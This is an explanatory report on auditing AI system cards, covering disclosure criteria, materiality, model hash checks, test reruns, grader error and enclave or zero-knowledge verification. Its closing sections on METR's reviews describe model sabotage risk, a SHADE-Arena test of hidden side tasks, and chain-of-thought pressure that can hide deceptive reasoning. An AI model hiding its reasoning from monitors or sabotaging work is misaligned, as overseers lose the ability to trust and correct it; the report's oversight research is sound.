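An international network of government AI institutes, whose members include the European Union, Japan, the UK and the US, issued best-practice guidance in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the guidance should make different bodies' evaluations easier to compare. The guidance deals more with how to run a test than with what a developer must publish about one. A working group at the engineering body IEEE approved a first draft of standard P8000.1 in April 2026. The standard sets criteria and scores for an AI system's trustworthiness, including its robustness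 and safety, so it would apply to the system rather than the system card.

No body appears to have finished a list of criteria that covers a whole system card yet. NIST, the US standards agency, announced two "zero drafts", early texts that it planned to hand to a private standards organisation. One covers AI testing; the other covers documentation of models and data, and could become the closest thing to official description criteria. A group of experts was due to recommend in November 2026 whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

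### An illustrative set of criteria

The draft below adapts the approach of SOC 2's nine description criteria to a system card. It is only an illustration, and no standards body has reviewed it.

| Subject | What the card must state |
|---|---|
| 1. Model version and configuration | The exact version behind each result, the version released, and any differences between them |
| 2. Tests run and omitted | Every test the developer ran to inform its release decision, including abandoned ones, and any test that its own policy required but it did not run |
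| 3. Elicitation effort | The prompts, extra training, tools and number of attempts used to get the model's best performance, and the staff time and computing power spent |
| 4. Harness | The software and settings around the model, and the results from any other harness the developer used for the same test |
| 5. Results with uncertainty | The score, the number of tasks and runs, the grading method, the margin of error, and any threshold, with the date the developer set it |
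| 6. Safeguards in force | The safeguards active during each test and at release, and who is exempt from them |
| 7. Incidents | Each event, up to a stated date, that the developer's own policy classes as serious, with its nature, timing, extent and outcome |
| 8. Known limits | Weaknesses in the model or the tests that staff or outside testers recorded and that could change how a reader interprets the card |

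SOC 2's general rule against omitting or distorting important information would apply to all eight, and would cover a misleading summary such as the one Simula criticised in Anthropic's June card.

The third criterion requires the developer to report facts about elicitation and does not use the word "sufficient". Two auditors can agree that a developer spent 200 hours on elicitation, even if they disagree about whether that was enough. But a developer could spend two hours, say so, and still meet the criterion, and readers would have to notice how little work that was.

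The second criterion would be the hardest to apply. Developers constantly test models informally, and nobody wants a list of every attempt. But if the developer can decide afterwards which tests were informal, it can put the embarrassing ones in that category. An auditor could reduce the problem by asking the developer to register its main tests before seeing the results.

Because criterion 8 depends on written records, it gives staff a reason not to write down their doubts. An auditor would therefore need to interview the testers as well as read their files.

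Someone other than the developers should have the final say over such a list. Developers know best which details matter, but a list they wrote alone might well lack the second criterion.

### When an error matters

Even with good criteria, an auditor has to decide which errors are material. The size of an error is a poor guide.

Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds on 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. The card reports that the model succeeded on 23 of 50 tasks (46%) and concludes that it is below the threshold. An auditor finds that the grading software rejected some correct answers, and regrading raises the score to 26 tasks (52%).

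Suppose that on another 50-task test with the same 50% threshold, the card reports 12% and the correct figure is 18%. The error is again six points, or three tasks, but the model is well below the threshold either way, so the error probably would not change anyone's decision about safeguards. The first error is material because it reverses the card's conclusion.

Financial auditors already consider more than the size of a misstatement when they judge whether it is material. In 1999, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned against relying only on a percentage, such as 5%, because a small misstatement can make a loss look like a profit or hide a breach of a loan agreement.

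A test's margin of error does not excuse wrong grades, though the developer might reply that six points is within that margin. For a score *p* on *n* independent tasks, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 46% on 50 tasks has a margin of 14 points, giving a range of 32% to 60%. The reply has some force, since a reader who saw that range would know that the test could not show which side of the threshold the model was on. But the margin accounts only for chance in which tasks the test included, and the developer's policy depends on the score itself. With the same score on 1,000 tasks, the margin would be only 3 points, and a reader who saw a range of 43% to 49%, entirely below the threshold, would be confident in a false conclusion.

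An auditor could use the threshold to set a tolerance before checking any grades. In the first test the reported score is 4 points below the threshold, so understating the score by 4 points or more would be material. In the second test the gap is 38 points. The gap is only a starting point, because readers also use scores for other purposes, such as comparing models. If the previous model scored 15% on the second test, a card reporting 12% would suggest that the new model was less capable, when it was actually more capable. Several errors that are too small to matter separately can also be material together, especially if they all make the model look safer.

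This method works only if the developer has a threshold, and readers can follow it only if the threshold is public. Reed and colleagues examined the spring 2025 reports and found that Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests, while OpenAI used indicative ones internally. They noted that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. In that case, an auditor would have to ask the decision-makers what a score of 52% would have changed, and rely partly on their answer.

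If the developer corrects the card to 52% and rewrites the conclusion, the auditor can still give a clean opinion. If it refuses, the auditor would at least have to qualify the opinion.

### Omissions and redactions

Suppose the developer with the 50% threshold ran the dangerous tasks with four harnesses and got scores of 31%, 38%, 46% and 57%, but published only the 46%. Leaving out the 57% is material because that score shows the model can pass the threshold with the right tools. The 31% is probably not a material omission, since a score from a weaker harness is little evidence of what the model could do at its most dangerous. In a commercial test, the low scores are the material ones, because a customer choosing a coding model needs to know about them.

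McCaslin and colleagues describe several kinds of selective reporting. A developer may publish only the results from a version with safeguards, which can make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. In ordinary capability tests, some companies have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. Worse cases have occurred in other industries. McCaslin and colleagues say that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

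Developers also omit some details for good security reasons. Under STREAM, a developer may withhold sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them. The standard's sample redacted test question hides the pathogen and the genetic changes but shows the model's task and how hard the question was relative to the rest of the test.

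An auditor could apply the same approach to a whole card by reading the withheld passages and asking whether the public text is still fair without them. Removing a virus's name would rarely mislead a reader, but it would be a distortion to keep a sentence about the model's "limited assistance" while removing the fact that it completed every step of a protocol. The developer could usually correct this by describing the result in general terms. If even a general description would be dangerous, the auditor might have to qualify the opinion.

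### Liability and yes-or-no questions

These judgments carry a legal risk for auditors. Financial auditors can be liable for false assurance. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) cites one respondent, ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, which thought that if the same applied to AI, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. NTIA does not adopt this view. It notes that, without agreed standards, an audit may have to weigh several factors instead, and that the auditor must then disclose the audit's scope and method so readers can understand the result.

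Auditors would understandably prefer narrow questions, because the answers are easier to defend in a lawsuit. An auditor sued for stating that a developer set its threshold before running the test can produce the dated file. To defend a statement that the developer's elicitation was adequate, the auditor would have to rely on a professional judgment that another expert may well reject.

An audit made up only of easy questions could be accurate and nearly useless. Some respondents to NTIA warned of rote checklist compliance and "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to prevent superficial compliance but also to limit subjective judgment, so they broke vague questions into specific ones. For example, they asked about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key, rather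 than asking whether a report describes how the test was developed.

Breaking a criterion into smaller questions would work for most of the eight draft criteria, but not for the general rule against distortion, because whether a summary gives a fair impression of 200 pages has to be judged as a whole. Accountants already sign opinions that depend on judgments of this kind, but they can draw on decades of guidance and court cases about what is material in a set of accounts. Nothing comparable exists yet for system cards.

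## How would an auditor test the statements in a system card?

An auditor would compare each statement in a system card with the developer's records and, where possible, repeat some of the work behind it. In the invented example below, a developer called Fellside has published a short system card for its model, Tarn 2, covering March to May, and an auditor has agreed to give an opinion on it.

| Kind of statement | What Fellside states | What the auditor needs |
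|---|---|---|
| Which model this is | Every result comes from the version of Tarn 2 that the public uses. | The weights of the tested and released versions, and the settings of the public service |
| How the test was run | Fellside sent the model 2,000 harmful requests, once each, with the chemistry classifier switched off. | The dated test plan, the requests, the test code, and records of every computing job |
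| What the test found | The model refused 1,960 of the requests (98%). | All 2,000 transcripts and grades, and a way to run the model |
| Which safeguards operate | From March to May, the classifier screened every public request, and staff reviewed flagged accounts within a day. | Traffic logs, classifier logs, the history of changes, and the review records |
| What Fellside concludes about risk | Tarn 2 does not give a novice meaningful help in making a chemical weapon. | The evidence the decision-makers saw, their minutes, and interviews with them and the testers |

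The auditor would probably work on Fellside's own computers, because the company would not want copies of its weights to leave the building. It then matters who extracts the evidence, because a log the auditor copies directly from the system is stronger evidence than a spreadsheet the testing team prepared for the audit.

### Checking that it is the same model

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the file produces a different hash. The auditor calculates one hash from the weights that the test loaded and another from the weights that the public service loads. If the hashes match, the two sets of weights are almost certainly identical.

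Suppose the records show that Fellside tested one version in February and then trained the model for two more days before releasing it. The statement in the card is false, even if both versions would have scored 98%. Fellside could correct it by naming the tested version and explaining the difference, as OpenAI did for o1.

A hash mismatch can also have a harmless cause. Companies often store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. This is called quantisation, and it changes the hash. The auditor would then need a record of the conversion and some evidence that the model still behaves the same way.

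The auditor compares the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the sampling settings and the safeguards as well as the weights, because the same weights behave differently under different instructions and software. Software faults can matter as much as deliberate changes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that went undetected in Anthropic's service for weeks. It stopped the software from selecting the most likely next words, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

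Testing the public service from outside is a poor substitute for this access. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that red teaming can expose faults but cannot verify that a company is serving the expected version of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that new techniques may detect significant changes to the weights through a public interface, but researchers need to better understand the limits of these techniques.

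An auditor with access to a trusted copy of the model can use the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token *i* a score, ℓ*ᵢ*. Many systems then add random noise, *gᵢ*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and choose the token with the highest total:

*zᵢ* = ℓ*ᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*

The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If Fellside logged its seeds, the auditor can recreate the noise, feed a saved transcript through the trusted copy, and compare the token the copy picks at each position with the one in the transcript. The gap is the *z* of the copy's token minus the *z* of the transcript's token, so it is zero when they agree. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens was enough to separate a model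 quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. For one of the models tested, a temperature of 1.1 was hard to distinguish from 1.0 when the two parties might be using different types of chip. But for Fellside's card, the main question is whether the released weights could have produced the saved transcripts, and an auditor could answer that well with this method.

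### Tracing the test from plan to logs

The auditor traces the sentence in the card back to the test plan, the code, the job that ran the code, and the 2,000 transcripts to see whether the published test took place as described. For example, the auditor checks that the classifier was off and that no request went to the model twice.

This check does not show whether Fellside ran other tests and left them out, so the auditor also works in the opposite direction, from the tests that were run to the system card. This requires a list of every job that used both the model and the harmful requests. The list should preferably come from the computing cluster's scheduler or billing records, which the testing team would find much harder to delete than a folder of bad results.

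Suppose the list contains three jobs. The first crashed after 212 requests, the second finished with a refusal rate of 94.6%, and the third produced the published 98%. The testers explain that they used an outdated system prompt in the second job. The auditor can check this against the saved prompt and ask when they noticed the mistake. A message written before the results came in is much better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. Even if the explanation is true, leaving out the abandoned run would be a failure if the criteria require Fellside to disclose it.

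Abandoned runs matter because a developer that can choose among several results will usually choose a flattering one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Singh and others, who found that one leading company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the best.

Chance alone can make such a choice misleading. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 200 tasks, its score on a single run will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of 27 runs would typically be about two standard deviations above the average, which would let the developer publish a score of 57%. Every transcript behind that score would be genuine, so an auditor who only traced the published score back to its logs would find nothing wrong.

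### Rerunning the test

Next, the auditor counts the refusals in the saved grades and confirms that there are 1,960. Then the auditor reruns a random 300 of the 2,000 requests on the released model, which refuses 285, or 95%.

Some difference is normal, so the auditor needs to know whether chance could explain this one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a language-model test in this way, as an experiment whose precision researchers can calculate. Treating the two samples as independent, the combined refusal rate is 2,245 out of 2,300, or about 97.6%. The difference between the two rates, divided by its standard error, is:

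*z* = (0.98 − 0.95) / √(0.976 × 0.024 × (1/2,000 + 1/300)) ≈ 3.2

If the true rate had not changed, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the auditor has to look for another explanation.

This test could easily miss a smaller problem. If the true refusal rate were 97%, the auditor would expect about nine failures in 300 requests, compared with six at the card's 98%. The rerun would need at least 12 failures for the difference from the card's figure to be statistically significant at the customary 5% level. A rerun that agrees with the card is therefore fairly weak evidence that the figure is correct to the nearest percentage point.

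The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose Fellside's testers had written 20 versions of each of 100 requests. A model that answers one version will often answer the others as well, so the 2,000 requests would provide less information than 2,000 independent ones. If *m* is the number of versions of each request and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes, the variance increases by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 versions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. If the auditor reran 15 complete groups of 20, *z* would fall from 3.2 to about 1.4, and chance would be a reasonable explanation. Before doing any arithmetic, the auditor should ask how the testers wrote the requests.

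### Why a rerun may differ

Language models often give different answers to the same request because their software chooses words partly at random. Answers can still vary when that randomness is removed. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to one model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

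Rounding can make a model respond differently to the same input. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one token, which may change everything the model writes afterwards. Special software can remove much of this variation if the hardware stays the same, but an auditor may not have identical hardware.

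Rounding would not normally make a model more willing overall to answer harmful requests, since it should change refusals into answers about as often as the reverse. A consistent fall of three points suggests that something else has changed, perhaps the system prompt, the temperature, the reply length limit, or the test software.

A change in the grader could also explain the different result. With thousands of transcripts, a developer will usually have another language model grade them, and that model may have changed since the original test. The auditor can check this by having both versions of the grader assess both sets of transcripts. If the newer version also gives the original transcripts a rate of 95%, the difference comes from a change in the grader, not in Tarn 2.

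A grader can also be consistently wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for correcting a reported rate, *p*:

corrected rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here, *q*₁ is the share of refusals that the grader labels correctly, and *q*₀ is the share of harmful answers that it labels correctly. Suppose Fellside's grader correctly labels every refusal but only 60% of harmful answers. The corrected rate is (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.60, or about 96.7%. The grader labelled 40 answers as failures, but the estimated total is about 67. The auditor would have to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from transcripts that people had graded, so the corrected rate would have its own margin of error.

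### Regrading a sample

The auditor draws 150 of the original 2,000 transcripts at random and asks two chemists to grade them without seeing Fellside's grades. They find no errors.

If a share *e* of all the grades were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 150 would contain no errors would be (1 − *e*)¹⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 2%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 2%. For a reasonably large sample with no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same limit.

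An error rate of 2% would mean 40 wrong grades, as many as the failures Fellside reported. If all 40 were harmful answers that the grader had counted as refusals, the original refusal rate would be 96%, and chance could easily explain the auditor's 95% (*z* of about 0.8). A clean sample of 150 therefore does not quite rule out bad grading as the explanation. With 600 clean transcripts, the upper limit would fall to 0.5%, or ten wrong grades, and the auditor could be much more confident that something else caused the difference.

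To look for errors without reading 600 randomly chosen transcripts, the auditor could read the longest replies that the grader counted as refusals. A refusal usually takes only a few sentences, so these replies are the most likely to be answers that the grader missed. They can't be used in the calculation above, because they are not a random sample.

Finally, the auditor compares the requests that the model refused in the original test but answered in the rerun. In the original logs, each one has an extra sentence telling the model to refuse anything dangerous. Fellside's test code added it automatically. The public service doesn't add it, and the auditor missed it when comparing the system prompts because it was in the test code. When the auditor adds the sentence and repeats the rerun, Tarn 2 refuses 294 of the 300 requests, or 98%.

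Fellside therefore reported a real result but left out a condition that changed it. It could disclose the sentence, or rerun all 2,000 requests without it and publish the new figure. If Fellside did neither, the auditor would have to decide whether the omission was material. It probably is material to a reader who wants to know how the public version behaves.

### Testing the safeguard over three months

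The auditor can check the settings to confirm that the classifier exists and is on at the time of the check. Fellside's statement covers three months, so the auditor also needs evidence from the rest of the period.

An auditor who samples public requests and checks that the classifier screened each one could easily miss a short failure. Suppose Tarn 2 answered 400 million requests in the period and the classifier screened 399.2 million of them. A random sample of 60 requests would include none of the unscreened 0.2% almost nine times in ten.

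The auditor would do better to compare the two totals, which differ by 800,000 requests, or a little over four hours of average traffic. The daily figures show that nearly all of the gap arose on one night in April, when the classifier's servers were overloaded. Fellside had designed the service to let requests through if the classifier took too long to respond. The classifier existed throughout the period and worked properly before and after that night, but the statement that it screened every public request is false.

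The auditor also examines the list of exempt accounts and the history of changes to the classifier. If Fellside excluded exempt traffic from both totals, neither would include an account that an engineer exempted for a day and forgot about. The auditor can also send some harmful requests through ordinary accounts at unannounced times. This has to happen during the period, so Fellside would need to hire the auditor before it ended, and preferably before it began.

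Sampling works better for the claim that staff reviewed every flagged account within a day, because there is no total to compare. The auditor draws 60 accounts at random from the list of flagged accounts and compares the time of each flag with the time of the review. If all 60 reviews were on time, the share of late reviews is probably below 5%. That would not support the claim that every review was on time, although a reader might accept it as close enough.

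None of these checks measures how well the classifier recognises dangerous requests. If Fellside stated in its card that the classifier caught 99% of them, the auditor would have to test that figure separately, in the same way as the refusal rate.

### Checking the basis of a conclusion about risk

Fellside gives three reasons for concluding that Tarn 2 does not meaningfully help a novice make a chemical weapon. The model scored below a set threshold on a laboratory troubleshooting test, four chemists who used it thought it added little to a web search, and the classifier would block most attempts to misuse the model.

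The auditor can examine each reason. The troubleshooting score needs the same checks as the refusal rate, plus evidence that Fellside set the threshold before seeing the result. The auditor reads the chemists' original notes and interviews them. One chemist had written that Tarn 2 corrected a mistake that would have stopped a novice from continuing, but Fellside's card omits this. The auditor also asks whether the decision-makers knew about the April failure when they relied on the classifier.

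These are errors in the stated basis for the conclusion, and Fellside can correct them. It might add the chemist's disagreement and the April failure, and explain why it still reached that conclusion.

As with Anthropic's CB-2 decision, the auditor could then give an opinion on how Fellside reached its conclusion, but could not certify the conclusion as a measured fact, because there is no count of "meaningful help" to check it against. Whether the troubleshooting test measures the danger is a separate problem.

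Financial auditors already deal with uncertain judgments, such as a bank's estimate of how many of its loans will go unpaid. They examine the method, the data and the assumptions. A year or two later, they can also compare the estimate with the actual losses. This gives the bank a reason to be careful and shows the auditor which assumptions to doubt. An auditor would get much less feedback on Fellside's conclusion, because chemical attacks are rare and a year without one would be only weak evidence that Fellside was right.

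### Proving a result without revealing the model

Readers of the audit opinion would have to trust the auditor, because they could not see the weights or the transcripts. Researchers are looking for ways to prove that a published result came from a particular model while keeping the model secret. Some methods use mathematics alone, and others use special hardware.

A zero-knowledge proof allows one party to convince another that it did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers it used. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test results. The method works as follows:

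1. The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic rules. This produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. It runs the test normally and saves each input and output.
3. For each pair, it makes a proof that secret weights with a particular hash turn that input into that output.
4. It publishes the proofs together, either with all the outputs or with a further proof that reveals only the final score.

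Publishing only the score would suit a test on chemical weapons, because the outputs may be dangerous. A customer who later doubts an answer from the public service can ask the developer to prove that the answer came from weights with the same hash as those tested.

A proof takes seconds to check but much longer to make. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had about 250,000 parameters (weights), while commercial models have billions. Each proof took 46 minutes and used a 219-gigabyte key, and a language model needs a separate proof for every token. If Tarn 2 were that small and its 2,000 replies averaged 200 tokens, Fellside would need 400,000 proofs, which would take about 35 years on one machine, though several machines could share the work.

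Newer systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one of them, zkLLM, at 388 seconds per proof on Llama-2-7B. It also describes a quicker method, in which the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals the values along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4, but the proofs were larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. This method is faster because it checks only part of the calculation, much as an auditor checks a sample.

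Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, converted a larger model, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), into a form that allows such proofs. But Wang timed proofs only for individual parts of the model, and one matrix multiplication took nearly 57 hours on a workstation. Wang expects graphics chips to make this faster by several orders of magnitude, though no one has yet timed a proof for the complete model. The conversion also replaced the model's decimal arithmetic with whole numbers and approximated some rare values. A proof would therefore apply only to the converted model, and an auditor would still need evidence that it behaved like the original.

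Statements about training would need different proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proving how a developer trained a language model and estimates how long the proofs would take for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The estimates come from adding up the times of separate operations on artificial data, not from proving a complete training run.

### Running the test inside trusted hardware

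Some chips can create an enclave, a protected area that encrypts the data it is working on so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer. It uses this key to sign a statement of exactly which software is running, which engineers call an attestation. (This is a computer's signature, not an accountant's attestation engagement.)

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer can first quantise the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and quantised versions. This would solve the innocent mismatch described earlier. The developer then loads the encrypted model into an enclave and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement giving the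 result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Anyone can look up that statement in a public log. When the public later uses the model, an enclave can sign each reply to show that it came from the tested version.

They tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave could not use a graphics chip, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 in an ordinary run on a graphics chip. Each token cost about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Generating Fellside's 400,000 tokens in the enclave would still cost only about $23 and take two and a half days.

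The quantised model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the full-precision version scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a difference in how much text each version could take in at once. If a developer published the enclave's score as the full model's score, the statement would be wrong even though the signature was valid.

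*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to individual lines in a model card. A small program inside the enclave loads a model and a test set, calculates the model's accuracy, and signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test set. A trusted third party can certify that the test set is suitable. The reader's software then checks the signatures, confirms that each program was authorised to make that kind of statement, and assembles the signed lines into a card. Other programs sign statements about the make-up of the training data, the training process and individual outputs.

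Signing the accuracy added less than 0.35% to the running time, but only compared with a model already running in an enclave. The largest model had 14.7 million parameters, and all the tests used ordinary processors. Duddu and colleagues also warn that their system guarantees that a calculation took place, but not that it was the correct one. If the program counted every reply as a refusal, the enclave would still sign the score of 100%.

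The most realistic trial so far was a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Trask and colleagues describe in their November 2026 paper. AVERI tested the model on private prompts from MLCommons, which produces benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it on its own prompts. The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Both sides checked the enclave's signed statement, encrypted and uploaded their material, and had to approve the code before it ran. The testers evaluated the model without seeing its weights or revealing their prompts to Google.

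This would help an auditor who wanted to rerun Fellside's test with new requests, since Fellside could not train the model on them afterwards. It would be less useful for checking the original 98% figure, because Fellside already has those requests.

The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud, and signed and verified the enclave's statement. Some of its code was also proprietary, so the testers couldn't inspect it all. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now slow down this kind of test more than computing overhead does. They do not publish the model's scores, and their figure of less than 5% for the overhead comes from an earlier source.

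| Method | Largest language model tested | Measured cost | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, zero-knowledge proofs | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | The cryptography |
| zkLLM, as reported by Karvonen and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per token, or about 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens | The cryptography |
| Schnabl and colleagues, attestable audits | 8 billion parameters, quantised | About 48 times the price per token on a graphics chip | The hardware provider, Amazon |
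| Duddu and colleagues, signed property cards | 2 million parameters (14.7 million for an image model) | Less than 0.35% beyond the cost of using an enclave | The chip manufacturer, and whoever certifies the programs and test data |
| Trask and colleagues, double-blind tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size not given) | Not measured | The chip manufacturers and Google |

The largest models need many chips working together, but the pilot with Gemini used only one graphics chip. Trask and colleagues describe protected clusters of chips as the next step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), citing an earlier source, reported in April that an enclave could not yet cover several graphics chips at once, though the chipmaker NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation of chips would allow it.

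Developers generally do not offer signed replies to the public either. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none made signed replies available through the interfaces that customers use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published a technical approach to running models in enclaves, though this does not show that Anthropic offers it as a product. The paper also describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt. An auditor could use such a list to confirm most of what Fellside states about the identity of its model.

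### What a valid proof leaves open

Fellside could have used any of these methods and still published a misleading card. The extra sentence in its test code would have been part of the calculation, so the proof would have been valid and the reported rate still 98%. Readers could have found the sentence only if Fellside had published the code and they had inspected it. South and colleagues acknowledge that proof of a test result is only as useful as the test. For example, the proof would not show whether the 2,000 requests were too easy to refuse.

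A proof also would not show that Fellside had left nothing out. Fellside could produce valid proofs for all 27 versions of a model and publish only the best one. A public log would help if every run had to appear in it from the start, but Fellside could still try the test privately on an ordinary computer and use the enclave only when it liked the result. To find those private runs, an auditor would need the computing records and interviews with the people who ran the tests.

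## How far have outside reviewers checked developers' own reports?

Outside reviewers at real developers have had much less access than the auditor of Fellside's invented card, who could read every log and rerun every test. Some test a model and let the developer include their results in its system card. Others get access to confidential material and read a report that the developer wrote about its own risks. A few have investigated an incident. Only the reviewers who read the developer's report do something close to an attestation engagement, and even they mostly judge whether its argument is convincing.

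### Outside tests in system cards

Many cards include results from outside groups, such as the UK AI Security Institute's tests in Anthropic's June card. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, surveys this practice as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send requests to the model and read its replies. Developers often left out the evaluators' methods, and sometimes their names. The contracts were usually confidential, so readers could not tell what an evaluator had been free to test or publish. The results also applied only to the version tested, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving evaluators a chance to retest them.

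These tests can still make a model safer. According to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in the UK and the US found safety problems before release, and the developers then addressed them. But an evaluator that contributes a passage to a system card is responsible only for its own tests, not for checking the rest of the card, and it may not control how the developer summarises its findings. Anthropic had to correct its account of Eleos's findings a day after publishing the Mythos Preview card. An auditor could use an outside group's results as evidence, but should get them directly from that group.

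### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

METR has gone further by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before or after publication and commenting on them publicly. Two of the three reviews below concern sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research |
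| Confidential material | The full report, a draft internal review, sample test data, evidence behind a threshold decision, and answers to a checklist | The full report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | A supplement with an internal review, monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey |
| METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion | Agreed | Agreed, with doubts about several supporting claims | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

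For the earliest of these, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. The list is rather like the letter in which management confirms its assertion to an auditor. One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for mentioning deception in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

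Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction was important because Anthropic's case relied partly on its ability to read the model's reasoning, and a model that has learned to avoid suspicious sentences in its reasoning may look more honest than it is. Anthropic may well have believed its first answer, but nobody would have corrected it if METR had accepted it.

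METR could check few of the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, and Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistency with the checklist. An auditor would have needed evidence beyond the answers of the company and its staff. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for training between earlier models and Opus 4.

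An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, including some new ones. Readers of a clean audit opinion don't normally learn how many errors the company corrected before the opinion was issued.

METR also judged Anthropic's redactions, which readers couldn't do themselves. It found that Anthropic had marked them accurately and had good reasons for them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five more redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought the public safety label should also mention operational security, and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

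### Two errors that closer reading found

The March review also describes a published result that Anthropic had come to doubt. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic called one SHADE-Arena result an approximate upper bound on what the model could do. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower.

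This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors. METR treated the error as minor, which is reasonable in a risk review because it made the model look more dangerous than it was. An auditor of the card would have asked Anthropic to correct the number or explain the problem. METR's list of issues that Anthropic resolved in its March revision does not include this one.

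The other error concerns a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Anthropic used the answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. In the sabotage report, it stated that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher. According to the system card, three had first said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then followed up with all five.

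In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers, and criticised Anthropic for slightly overstating the result. METR received more information for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It therefore called Anthropic's summary "not accurate". Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, and one had not given an answer.

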